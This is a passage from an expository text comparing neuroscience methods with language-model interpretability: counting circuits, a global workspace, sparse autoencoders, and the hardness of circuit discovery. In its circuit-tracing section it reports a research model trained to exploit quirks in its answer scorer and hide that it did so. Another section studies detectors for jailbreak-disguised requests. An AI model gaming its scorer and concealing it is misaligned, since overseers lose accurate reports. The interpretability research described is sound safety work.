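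cos(2(k − c − 5)°)

For a width of 50, the match is perfect at 45 characters and only 0.64 at 20. The head therefore responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the width. If the model stored the width and the character count as plain numbers, their product would keep growing with the count.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real curve. One head's rotation raised the similarity between the patterns for count and width from at most about 0.25 to nearly 1 at the right offset. One head isn't enough, because its response falls off on both sides of its peak, and the first one they found could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. They predicted from the geometry that there had to be other heads with different offsets, and they found them. The heads' combined output separates all the distances the model needs.

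The last step is to compare the space left with the length of the next word. Late in the model, these two quantities lie along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Untangling is supposed to produce this kind of arrangement in the visual system. Given one place where a line should end and one where it shouldn't, the boundary the researchers derived ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time.

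Interventions support the account. Deleting the six-dimensional space badly damaged predictions of line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. In one prompt, the next word, "aluminum", did not fit on the line. The researchers could control whether the model broke the line by replacing the average pattern for the true count, 42, with the average pattern for other counts.

### Are these place cells?

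In the 1970s, John O'Keefe and colleagues discovered cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place. Gurnee and colleagues compare these place cells with ten features they found in the model using a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, that overlaps with the ranges of its neighbours. The ranges get wider at higher counts, as they do in animals' sense of number. Other features respond at set distances from the end of the line, as boundary cells respond at set distances from a wall.

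The resemblance is real, but the method used to find the features may account for part of it. A place cell is a single neuron, while each of these features is a direction found by dictionary learning. Dictionary learning has to approximate a smooth curve with a few separate pieces, so it will tend to find features with overlapping ranges whether or not the model divides the curve into pieces. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing.

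The model also keeps its count differently from the eye-position integrator. The integrator adds each new movement to a value it already holds. At every token, the model's first-layer heads attend back towards the start of the line and estimate the count afresh, roughly by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of four characters and then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer already predict the count with an R² of 0.93. The two systems solve similar problems with different algorithms, as owls and guinea pigs do when they locate sounds.

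Gurnee and colleagues first tried to explain line-breaking with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They were looking for the wrong variables, such as a mixture of the count and the width, and did not expect the model to store the width only at line breaks. They learned what to look for from the dictionary features, and the same probes and interventions then became very useful. This is strong evidence against relying on borrowed tools without a hypothesis.

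### A workspace in a language model

The next study from Gurnee and others at Anthropic borrowed a theory from neuroscience as well as methods. Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s to explain why people have access to only some of what their brains do. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can describe a plan for where to go shopping but not how their brains adjust their posture. According to the theory, many specialised processes run separately and outside awareness. Information becomes accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited room, where many other processes can read it.

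The theory itself is disputed. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium reported an experiment with 256 people, designed with supporters of the workspace theory and of a rival, integrated information theory. The workspace theory predicted a new burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex when a picture disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. A central prediction of integrated information theory also failed.

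In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, the researchers looked for directions in a model's activations that tend to make it say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer they calculated

J = average of (change in the final layer) / (small change in this layer)

over many positions in 1,000 texts. This is a Jacobian like the M of fixed-point analysis, except that it runs from one layer to the last and is an average over many contexts. Multiplying J by the model's final table of word weights gives one direction for each word. The researchers call the patterns that combine a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, the J-space. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations.

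The researchers then examined which concepts were active in this space. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, "nine" appeared in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, though the model wrote neither. In another test, the model had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the J-space, and when the researchers replaced its direction with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

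The researchers chose these directions because they affect what the model says, so that effect is unsurprising. To test whether the directions do more than others that carry the same concept, they built patterns for the hidden steps by a separate method and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside was another weak signal that mattered much more than its variance suggests. It held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of cases, against 28 per cent for the part outside. When the researchers also prevented the outside part from changing the J-space later on, the outside part's success rate fell to 6 per cent.

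In a line-breaking task, no numbers appeared in the J-space while the model was continuing wrapped text, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can use a count for a routine task without the J-space, but needs the J-space to report it. A wider range of tasks showed a similar difference. When the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-space directions at each position, the model did much worse on questions with a hidden step, but hardly any worse at judging whether a text was positive or negative.

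Anthropic published invited comments with the study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache (2026) call the study a landmark. They helped develop the brain version of the theory, so they have an interest in its success, but they list substantial differences between the brain's workspace and the model's. The brain's workspace depends on loops that keep information active, and a transformer has no such loops within a single run. The theory predicts special neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. The J-space's roughly 25 active directions also seemed too many to them, since people can hold only about three or four things in mind.

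The researchers answered some of this with new experiments. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at any moment, and only one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache had also asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. When the researchers fed the model blends of two countries' names, early layers represented the two countries in proportion to the blend, but from about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the activations switched abruptly to one country or the other. This fits the theory, but the switch appeared in the activations as a whole and developed only somewhat faster in the J-space, so it is weak evidence that the J-space itself does the selecting.

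In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors say they are uncertain about parts of the case for a workspace, and very uncertain whether any of this bears on conscious experience. The researchers take no position on conscious experience. They acknowledge that their method can identify only concepts with a single-token name, and that they don't know what causes information to enter the J-space. Neel Nanda reproduced some of the findings in a model with public weights.

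The swaps and their controls are good evidence that these models reason partly through a small set of shared directions. That evidence doesn't depend on whether the brain theory is right, but the researchers used the theory to decide which experiments to try, as owl researchers did with Jeffress's delay lines.

### Pictures that fail on new inputs

Most of these studies replace a high-dimensional state with a simpler one, and the simplification may hold only for the inputs used to make it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the internal states, for example by keeping only the directions with the most variance. The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs but less well on new kinds, such as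 brackets nested more deeply than in training. A simplified version sometimes failed on new inputs that the original handled correctly, and sometimes did better than the original.

For example, suppose one direction in a layer is inactive until brackets are nested ten deep. If the training texts never go that deep, the direction has no variance on them, and discarding it has no effect there. But it may be the only direction that matters on a text with brackets nested twelve deep.

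In the character-counting study, for example, the heads that measure line width in ordinary prose look back from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text and found that they also look back to the symbols "@@", which mark positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the prompt about aluminum, without changing the line's length, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. A description based only on prose would have missed this behavior, which the researchers found because they looked for other things the heads do.

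### Grid cells that depended on the recipe

Grid cells, which Edvard and May-Britt Moser's laboratory reported in 2005, each fire at many places as a rat moves about, and these places form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 and 2019, several groups reported that networks trained to keep track of their position developed units with similar patterns. These results seemed to show that any good solution to the problem would contain grid cells, which would explain why the brain has them.

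Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained thousands of networks with different settings, and most learned to track position but few developed grids. Grids tended to appear when the networks were trained to output the activity of simulated place cells with an excited centre and an inhibited surround, and disappeared with other plausible training targets. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had, in effect, built the grids in through such choices.

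Sorscher and colleagues, who had published one of the original results, replied the same year that their theory already predicted which conditions produce grids. They argued that many of the failed networks didn't meet those conditions, so the failures confirmed the theory. Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that real place cells don't meet those conditions either.

The two sides largely agree about when grids appear in these networks but disagree about whether the necessary conditions resemble anything in a brain. In their reply, Sorscher and colleagues defend their mathematics well, but they give up the most attractive version of the original claim, since tracking position is evidently not enough to produce grid cells.

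None of this casts doubt on grid cells in animals, for which the population evidence is much stronger. In 2022, Gardner and colleagues recorded from hundreds of rat grid cells at once and found that their joint activity lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, as attractor theories had predicted. The activity stayed on the torus even while the rats slept and were not moving through space.

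## Sparse coding, from visual cortex to language models

Gurnee and colleagues made little progress in understanding how Claude breaks lines until they used a learned dictionary of features to work out what to look for. Such dictionaries go back to a 1996 theory of why cells in the visual cortex respond to edges.

### A dictionary for photographs

Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells each respond to a bar or edge at one angle and in one place. Neuroscientists call the pattern of light that excites a cell its receptive field. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried to explain the shapes of these receptive fields by the structure of natural scenes. A photograph of a forest contains only a small fraction of the edges it could contain. Given a suitable dictionary of picture elements, it should therefore be possible to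 describe any small patch with just a few of them, which is called a sparse code.

They approximated a patch I as a weighted sum

I ≈ a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … + aₙφₙ

where each φ is a small picture. The pictures are the same for every patch, and the coefficients a differ from patch to patch. A computer then looked for the pictures and coefficients that minimise

E = Σ (I − a₁φ₁ − … − aₙφₙ)² + λ(S(a₁) + … + S(aₙ))

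where Σ adds up the squared errors over all the pixels. The first part is the reconstruction error, which is small if the weighted sum looks like the patch. The second is a penalty on active elements, and λ sets how much it counts. In their main experiment S(a) was log(1 + a²), apart from a scaling constant. Two coefficients of 1 then cost 2 × log 2, or about 1.39. A single coefficient of √2 has the same total squared activity but costs only log 3, or about 1.10, so the penalty favours putting the activity into fewer elements.

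Olshausen and Field started with 192 random pictures and took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. For each patch, the computer found the best coefficients for the current pictures. After every 100 patches, it adjusted the pictures slightly to reduce the loss. After about 400,000 patches the pictures had settled, and most had become short stripes, each with its own position, angle and width, like the receptive fields of simple cells.

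Principal component analysis of natural scenes instead gives elements that spread over the whole patch. These elements look the same even after scrambling the photographs to remove the edges while keeping the overall amounts of coarse and fine detail.

Olshausen and Field also tested their method on artificial images, each made from a few known elements, such as single pixels or patches of stripes. The method recovered those elements from the images alone.

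### What the match shows about the cortex

The match with simple cells is impressive because the training used no neural recordings. It shows that requiring a code to keep the information in natural scenes while using few elements at a time is enough to produce the main spatial properties of these cells.

The match was only approximate. The learned elements were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real cells. The theory also left out a good deal, as Olshausen and Field acknowledge, including why many simple cells respond only to movement in one direction and how cells at later stages work.

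Similar results also don't show that the brain runs the procedure. Olshausen and Field expected other algorithms built on similar principles to give similar results, and the following year a method that looks for statistically independent elements produced them. The cortex may develop its receptive fields in another way, since kittens have some cells tuned to angle before they have seen anything. Evolution could have favoured a sparse code without each animal learning it. Olshausen and Field thought that a network using only local signals could carry out their procedure, but later modellers objected that each synapse would need information about the receptive fields of distant neurons.

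Predictions about something other than the shape of receptive fields test sparse coding better. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) considers dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions. The elements then overlap and compete to represent the same edge, so a cell should respond less when another cell matches the edge better. Neurons in the visual cortex suppress one another in roughly this way, but other theories also predict this suppression.

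### Three features in two units

AI researchers took up sparse coding because single units often respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. The problem is worse in language models. Amodei writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic's researchers found some units with a clear meaning, but that the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of many words and concepts.

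The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a layer represents more features than it has units. A layer of n units can have at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have many more that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction and few features are active at once, the network can represent them with little interference.

The smallest example has two units and three features, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart:

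d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the three directions stand for cats, cars and contracts. Unit 1 responds to all three, positively to cats and negatively to the others, so its tuning looks incoherent. If a text activates the cars direction with a strength of 2, the units' activations are 2d₂, or about (−1, 1.73). Describing this state unit by unit takes two numbers, neither of which means anything alone. With a dictionary of the three directions, it takes only one element with a coefficient of 2.

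Because there are more directions than dimensions, the same state has several descriptions. The three directions add up to zero, so the state (1, 0) can be written as d₁ or as 2d₁ + d₂ + d₃. If the penalty is the sum of the coefficients, it is 1 for the first description and 4 for the second, so minimising it selects the first.

Crowding is a problem for the network too, because a text equally about cats, cars and contracts produces the same activations, (0, 0), as a text about none of them. The arrangement works only because texts equally about all three are rare.

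### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns such a dictionary from a network's activations. Researchers usually train and use one as follows:

1. They run the model on a large amount of text, often hundreds of millions of tokens, and record the activations h at one layer.
2. An encoder computes a strength for every feature, z = f(Wh + b), where f turns negative values into zero.
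3. A decoder rebuilds the activations as ĥ = Dz + c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature.
4. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise |h − ĥ|² + α(z₁ + … + zₙ), the same combination of error and penalty that Olshausen and Field used.
5. Researchers collect the passages that activate each feature most and work out what they have in common, or ask another language model to do it.

In the example with two units, the encoder could use the three directions as its weights. For the activations 2d₂, it computes −1, 2 and −1, which f turns into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds the state exactly. But when cats and cars are both present with a strength of 1, the encoder gives each a strength of only ½, because their directions partly cancel. Olshausen and Field's method, which searched for the best coefficients for every patch, would avoid this error, but an encoder needs just one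 step, which makes it practical for billions of tokens.

The penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. With a single feature of strength 2, the loss (2 − z)² + αz is lowest at z = 2 − α/2, so an α of 0.2 gives an estimate of 1.9. Many recent autoencoders, called TopK autoencoders, drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each token.

Sparse autoencoders use nearly the same mathematics as Olshausen and Field's 1996 model, but for a different purpose. Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from photographs and compared its elements with neurons. Researchers train autoencoders on the activity of a network's units because they think the units are not the right elements. The theory's success in the visual cortex therefore supports the idea that sparse codes suit natural data, but it is much weaker evidence that a dictionary learned from a system's activity will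 reveal the system's own concepts.

### From one layer to millions of features

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a single-layer transformer. They broke the activity of 512 units into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew script. The Hebrew feature was effectively invisible in any single unit. In a blind comparison, the features were much easier to interpret than the units.

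The following year, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in pictures. One of them was the Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic later used to steer the model.

Amodei puts the total at over 30 million features and thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. But about 65 per cent of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so only about 12 million were in use.

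### Tracing a circuit

A list of features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) looks for the connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The paper compares the result to a wiring diagram of the brain.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, so its features can stand in for the layer's units. This one had 30 million features in total. The researchers ran a prompt through a version of the model with the features in place of those units, added correction terms wherever it differed from the original, and kept the original's attention patterns fixed. This let them calculate how much each active feature contributed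 to every later one. Finally, they removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the resulting diagram showed a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. It also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both two-step reasoning and a shortcut.

Lindsey and colleagues tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer Sacramento. They had labelled the features before the experiments, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. But they suppressed features by pushing them below zero, which is a stronger intervention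 than removing them.

In another case, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began the line, and when the researchers suppressed those for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended naturally in "habit". This is good evidence of planning in that poem, but the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined.

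The most relevant case for safety was a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known quirks in the program that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. One feature related to these quirks was active on all 100 test questions when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that formatting. One quirk was a preference for poems that end with an extra rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the related features cut the probability that the model would begin such a rhyme from about 48 to 12 per cent. The model's habit of recommending chocolate for any recipe depended mostly on other pathways in the model.

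Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, they say, it captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing. They judged success without a fixed criterion, and the prompts were not a random sample. Neuroscientists still have no comparable estimate for brain circuits.

### A simple probe does better

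By 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind had put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders and wanted to know whether they were useful in practice. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried using them to detect harmful requests to a Gemma 2 model, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). They trained detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to cope better with the new jailbreaks, because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

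An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt, where 1 means rating every harmful prompt above every harmless one. The best single feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. A detector using about 20 features fitted the training data well but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

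Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the rebuilt activations ĥ instead of the originals. It scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so the dictionary had lost information the probe used.

The features did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was detecting question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected this flaw, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

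Other tests had similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match dictionary features even at spotting flaws in datasets. They say in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising early results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Dictionary features also did no better than plain units in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

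As a result, the DeepMind team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues think the field has invested too much in the method, though they don't consider it useless.

### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe them, and measured how well the descriptions identified the words that activated the features. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. When the researchers gave each word a new random input pattern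 every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance.

The three directions in a plane suggest how this can happen. Suppose a random layer doubles the second number and keeps the first the same. The direction for cars changes from (−0.5, 0.87) to (−0.5, 1.73), but texts about cars still have a direction of their own. An autoencoder can find it and someone can correctly label it "cars", although the layer has learned nothing about cars. Heap and colleagues show in toy models that random layers may preserve sparse structure in this way or even add to it, but they do not determine which effect explains their results.

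Heap and colleagues showed that a high average score can't establish that the features come from training, but they did find a difference between trained and random models. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of abstract concepts, while in the random models they mostly stayed tied to one or a few words. Bricken and colleagues had also used similar scores to tell trained one-layer models from random ones.

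Accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a method has found the true features either. The 2026 paper *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports tests of four leading designs on artificial data with known features. Three of the designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71 per cent of the variance. Olshausen and Field's method had recovered every known element in its simple test images, so success must depend heavily on how the features are arranged. Nobody knows which artificial data most resemble a language model's activations.

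### Different dictionaries for the same activations

Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that the features a sparse autoencoder learns change with the size of its dictionary. Some features in a large dictionary carried information that a smaller one had missed, while others were variants of features in the smaller one. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's features and found that many features could be broken down further. For example, a feature for Einstein was partly a mixture of "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

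The penalty itself encourages such mixtures. Suppose that "blue" and "square" have directions at right angles, and a text about a blue square has a strength of 1 along each. Two separate features incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single "blue square" feature pointing halfway between them needs a coefficient of only √2 (about 1.41), so its penalty is lower. If blue squares are common and the dictionary has room for another feature, training will tend to add one for them, even if the network itself treats colour and shape separately.

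Features also vary between autoencoders of the same size. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at once. The researchers counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run had a feature within about 46 degrees of it, which is close in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

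By this measure, 52.2 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and 9.8 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more likely than the stable ones to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

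The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and another 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time. They also found roughly the right plane for the other 20, but the directions they found within it differed from run to run, and a feature in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Because a plane has only two dimensions, a few directions are enough to describe any point in it, and many different sets of directions work about equally well. The researchers don't claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

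About 8 per cent of features were still unstable after ten times more training than in the main experiment. The autoencoder's design made more difference, as this selection from their results shows.

| Design | Features active on average | Variance explained | Features that almost never recur | Features that almost always recur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the sum of strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
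| TopK, k = 32 | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK, k = 64 | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The older design with a penalty had almost no unstable features, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. A stable dictionary can still be wrong, since the same error may occur in every run, such as merging "blue" and "square" into one feature.

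Recurrence did distinguish a trained GPT-2 from a random one. Features from the random network rarely recurred, even though many of them had good descriptions. This test therefore detects an error that Heap and colleagues' scores did not detect.

### What defenders still claim

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the DeepMind team's experiment tested the wrong thing, because even a perfect dictionary of a model's concepts might not produce a detector that works better on new data than an ordinary probe. Smith and colleagues had similar doubts. But a member of their team answered that the size of the gap between the two still counted against the method, because it meant either that the model has no concept of harmful intent or that the dictionary had failed to find it.

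Another commenter pointed out that the concept a model uses may differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A probe learns whatever matches the labels, while a dictionary might find the model's own concept. If so, it seems fairer to test dictionaries by whether their features predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

Marks thinks features are most valuable when nobody has data that separate a good reason for an answer from a bad one. For example, a model may give an answer because it is true or because its user believes it, and the two usually agree. Marks and colleagues tried this on a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They identified the features related to gender and removed them, without needing examples in which gender and profession were unrelated. Deleting gendered words from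 the biographies was later found to work well too, and Marks accepts that this makes the result less impressive. The method might still be needed where there is no list of words to delete.

Many people had hoped that autoencoders would lead to a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, which safety researchers could then check for dangerous ones. Marks conceded that these people should change their minds. He regards the method as a sophisticated way of grouping activations, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and thinks that vague interpretability can be useful.

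The 2026 research mostly fits this modest view. Hu and colleagues treat features as one of many possible ways to divide up a model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues used features mainly to decide what to test. The Anthropic researchers who looked for a global workspace found their main directions without a learned dictionary.

Other researchers are trying to improve the dictionaries. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue that autoencoders trained on all kinds of text use up their limited number of features on common, generic patterns. They trained one only on medical text and got more specific features and better reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept those that recurred most often and trained briefly starting from those. The new dictionary was more stable and explained about as much variance as an ordinary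 one. This method takes several training runs instead of one, but the extra computation may be worthwhile for a feature that someone wants to rely on as a warning of deception.

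## How many experiments and how many rival explanations

Language models partly compensate when a part is removed, and one brain area can sometimes stand in for another, so researchers may have to remove several parts at once to find out what a system relies on. Each part can be either removed or kept, so n parts give 2ⁿ possible combinations. That is about a million for 20 parts and about 8 × 10⁹⁰ for the worm's 302 neurons.

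Faster experiments make little difference. A computer that tests a thousand subsets a second can get through every subset of 20 units in about 17 minutes, but would need about 35 years for 40 units. Testing only pairs takes far fewer experiments, since 302 neurons form 45,451 pairs. But if a network has three copies of the same part, removing any two of them changes nothing, and someone who tests only pairs may conclude that none of the three matters.

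A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A pack of 52 cards can be in about 8 × 10⁶⁷ orders, yet a person can sort a shuffled pack in minutes without trying them all. To show that the number of possibilities makes brains or networks hard to explain, someone has to prove that no such shortcut exists.

### A proof about ideal experiments

In *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding*, Ramaswamy (2019) assumes very favourable conditions for the experimenters. They know an animal's complete wiring, can record from, stimulate or silence any set of its neurons, and have a clear test of whether the animal performed a certain behaviour.

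A set of neurons is sufficient if the behaviour survives when all other neurons are silent. A set is vital if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient set, so silencing it abolishes the behaviour. Suppose the behaviour occurs when A and B both work or when C and D both work. The smallest sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. Silencing A alone changes nothing, but {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D} are all vital.

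Ramaswamy considers six questions about such sets, for example which sufficient set is the smallest, or how many minimal vital sets of a given size there are. A method that could always answer any one of them quickly would also solve hundreds of problems for which computer scientists have found no fast method in decades of trying. It would prove that P = NP, which means that whenever a computer can check an answer quickly, it can also find one quickly. Most computer scientists think this is false. Ramaswamy concludes that, in general, the number of experiments must grow exponentially with the number of neurons. (Strictly, the assumption that P and NP differ rules out only methods whose cost grows like a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential growth requires a stronger assumption, which many computer scientists also accept.)

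Ramaswamy also points out that few experiments are possible in practice. Most of the animals that neuroscientists care about have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person has roughly 86 billion neurons and lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so even one experiment every second for life would not test each neuron once. The worm is an exception, because even two weeks is over a million seconds.

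### Hard and easy questions about a network

Artificial networks don't die, and researchers can run as many copies as they can afford, but the problem of missing shortcuts remains. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies networks made of plain layers of units, which transformers also contain. Researchers know every weight in such a network, so the obstacle is calculation, not measurement. In this selection from the paper's results for given inputs, "hard" means that no method can always answer quickly unless P = NP.

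| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can k or fewer units produce the same output with all the others silent? | Hard |
| Can silencing k or fewer units change the output? | Hard |
| Can copying the activations of k or fewer units from one run into others reproduce that run's output? | Hard |
| Do k or fewer units overlap with every sufficient set? | Hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any k units from a given set? | Hard, but manageable if the given set is small |
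| Which units respond strongly to one group of inputs and weakly to another? | Easy |
| What is one sufficient set, of any size, and one unit that it can't lose? | Easy |

The first four questions remain hard even if the network is shallower, the circuit only has to be nearly as small as possible, or the method only has to be right most of the time. Finding a small circuit that works for every possible input is harder still. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why simplified models can match the original on familiar inputs but fail on new ones, as Friedman and colleagues found.

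The last question in the table has a simple shortcut. The behaviour occurs when no units are silent and doesn't occur when all of them are, so if an experimenter silences the units one by one, in any order, the behaviour must break at some point. To find a break quickly, the experimenter can start by silencing the first half of the list. If the behaviour still occurs, there is a break in the second half, and otherwise there is one in the first. Repeatedly halving the range this way finds a break among 302 units in nine tests. The units still active just before the break are a sufficient set, but they aren't sufficient without the next unit on the list.

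Such a set may contain many units that do nothing useful. According to Adolfi and colleagues, automatic methods that remove one part at a time, such as ACDC, are well suited to finding such sets but unlikely to find the smallest ones. This would explain why these methods often produce interesting circuits with superfluous parts.

Experimenters can easily find units with clear tuning, but tuning is weak evidence of what a unit does. Questions about causes would be more informative, but many of them are hard to answer.

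### Worst cases and typical ones

These proofs concern the worst case. They show that every fast method fails on some networks, but a network trained on text may not be one of them. Ramaswamy accepts this, but expects circuits with more complex jobs to be at least as hard, because the hard circuits in the proof look rather simple. That doesn't follow, since the proof works by building circuits that encode difficult puzzles, and there is no obvious reason why evolution or training would produce such circuits.

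Engineers often solve problems that are hard in the worst case. For example, good programs solve many large practical cases of satisfiability, the problem of finding true or false values that make a long logical formula true. Adolfi and colleagues proved that several of the circuit questions can be translated into satisfiability problems, so researchers might be able to use those programs to answer them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

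Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing methods often give conflicting results and find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are only indirect evidence, since a method can also fail because its inventors chose a poor measure of success.

A stronger reply is that a good explanation doesn't have to answer these questions. Nobody has found the smallest set of owl neurons that can locate a sound. Carr and Konishi measured delays at different depths because Jeffress had proposed delay lines, and a few such measurements ruled out many alternatives. The complexity results are a serious objection to searching for circuits without a hypothesis, but a weaker one to testing a circuit already proposed. It can still be very hard to confirm that the proposed circuit works for every possible input.

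### Thousands of perfect explanations

Even when researchers find an explanation that passes their tests, another may pass them too. A very small network shows how. Its inputs A and B are each 0 or 1, and it has two units,

p = f(A + B) and q = f(A + B − 0.5)

where f turns negative values into zero. Its output is 3p − 4q, which computes XOR, so the answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

| Inputs | p | q | Output |
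|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

If p counts as "on" above 0.5 and q counts as "on" above 1, then p detects at least one 1, q detects two, and the output is "p and not q". If p instead counts as "on" only above 1.5 and q counts as "on" above 0.25, the two units swap roles. Both explanations fit every recording perfectly.

An intervention can decide between the two explanations here. Suppose we run the network with one input at 1, but set p to 0, the value it has when both inputs are 0. If p detects at least one 1, the output should change to 0. If p detects two 1s, it was already "off", so the output should stay at 1. The output is actually −2, which is far from 1, so p can't be the unit that detects two 1s.

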